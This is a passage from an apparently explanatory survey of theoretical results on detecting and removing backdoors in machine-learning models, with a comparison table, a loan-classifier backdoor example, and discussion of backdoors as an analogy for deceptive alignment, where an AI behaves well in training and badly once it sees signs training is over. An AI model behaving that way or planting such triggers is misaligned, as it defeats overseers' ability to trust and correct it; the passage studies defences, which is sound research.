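| Christiano and colleagues | Single inputs | Chance | The whole model | Possible when dε is small, but not efficiently for all circuits |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Whole models | – | The model's answers or its weights, depending on the construction | Infeasible for some models |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Whole models | – | The whole model | Infeasible if sparse PCA is hard |
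| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024 | Removal instead of detection | The attacker | The model's answers | Possible for some simple true relationships |
| Ball and colleagues | Single inputs | The attacker | The prompt, but not the model's weights | Infeasible for some models |

In steganography, randomness protects the hider, who draws the secret key. In the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues, it protects the defender, because the trigger is drawn at random and the attacker learns it only after choosing the original function.

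Real attackers usually choose their triggers, and they can adjust both the trigger and the model until the two work together. The random draw is more realistic when an attacker sells access to a backdoor. In an example from the 2022 paper, a dishonest company trains a bank's loan classifier and then charges customers to alter their applications so that the bank approves the loans. The company has to work with whatever application each customer brings.

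The 2024 paper on removal reverses the assumption by letting the attacker choose the input, while nature chooses the distribution and the true answers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies another game in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker chooses the inputs, and also finds a defence for every task with bounded VC dimension. Neither assumption is simply harder for the defender, because the reversal gives the attacker control of the input but removes control of the distribution.

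Christiano and colleagues have doubts about how far their game applies. They designed it as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly when it finds signs that training is over. Hilton (2024) explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that the motivation is that current training methods improve average behaviour but give no good guarantee about the worst case. In the analogy, the trigger is an input that contains a sign that training is over. But that input depends on the system's own reasoning rather than on chance, and nobody has found a good way to put this into the rules of a game.

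This matters most for learning and voting, which succeeds in the game because random samples usually avoid the trigger. If ordinary training produced the deceptive behaviour, training a new model on samples of the old one's answers could produce it again. ARC concludes that the method seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might identify the part of the model that determines whether training is over, but they have few examples.

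They also suggest changing the rules. The attacker could choose the trigger as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or could have limited computing power. The defender could also see a record of how the attacker built the function. In the obfuscation attack, this record would contain the original key, so the defender could easily find the trigger. A company that trained its own model has a comparable record in its data and training logs, but a buyer who receives only the finished weights does not.
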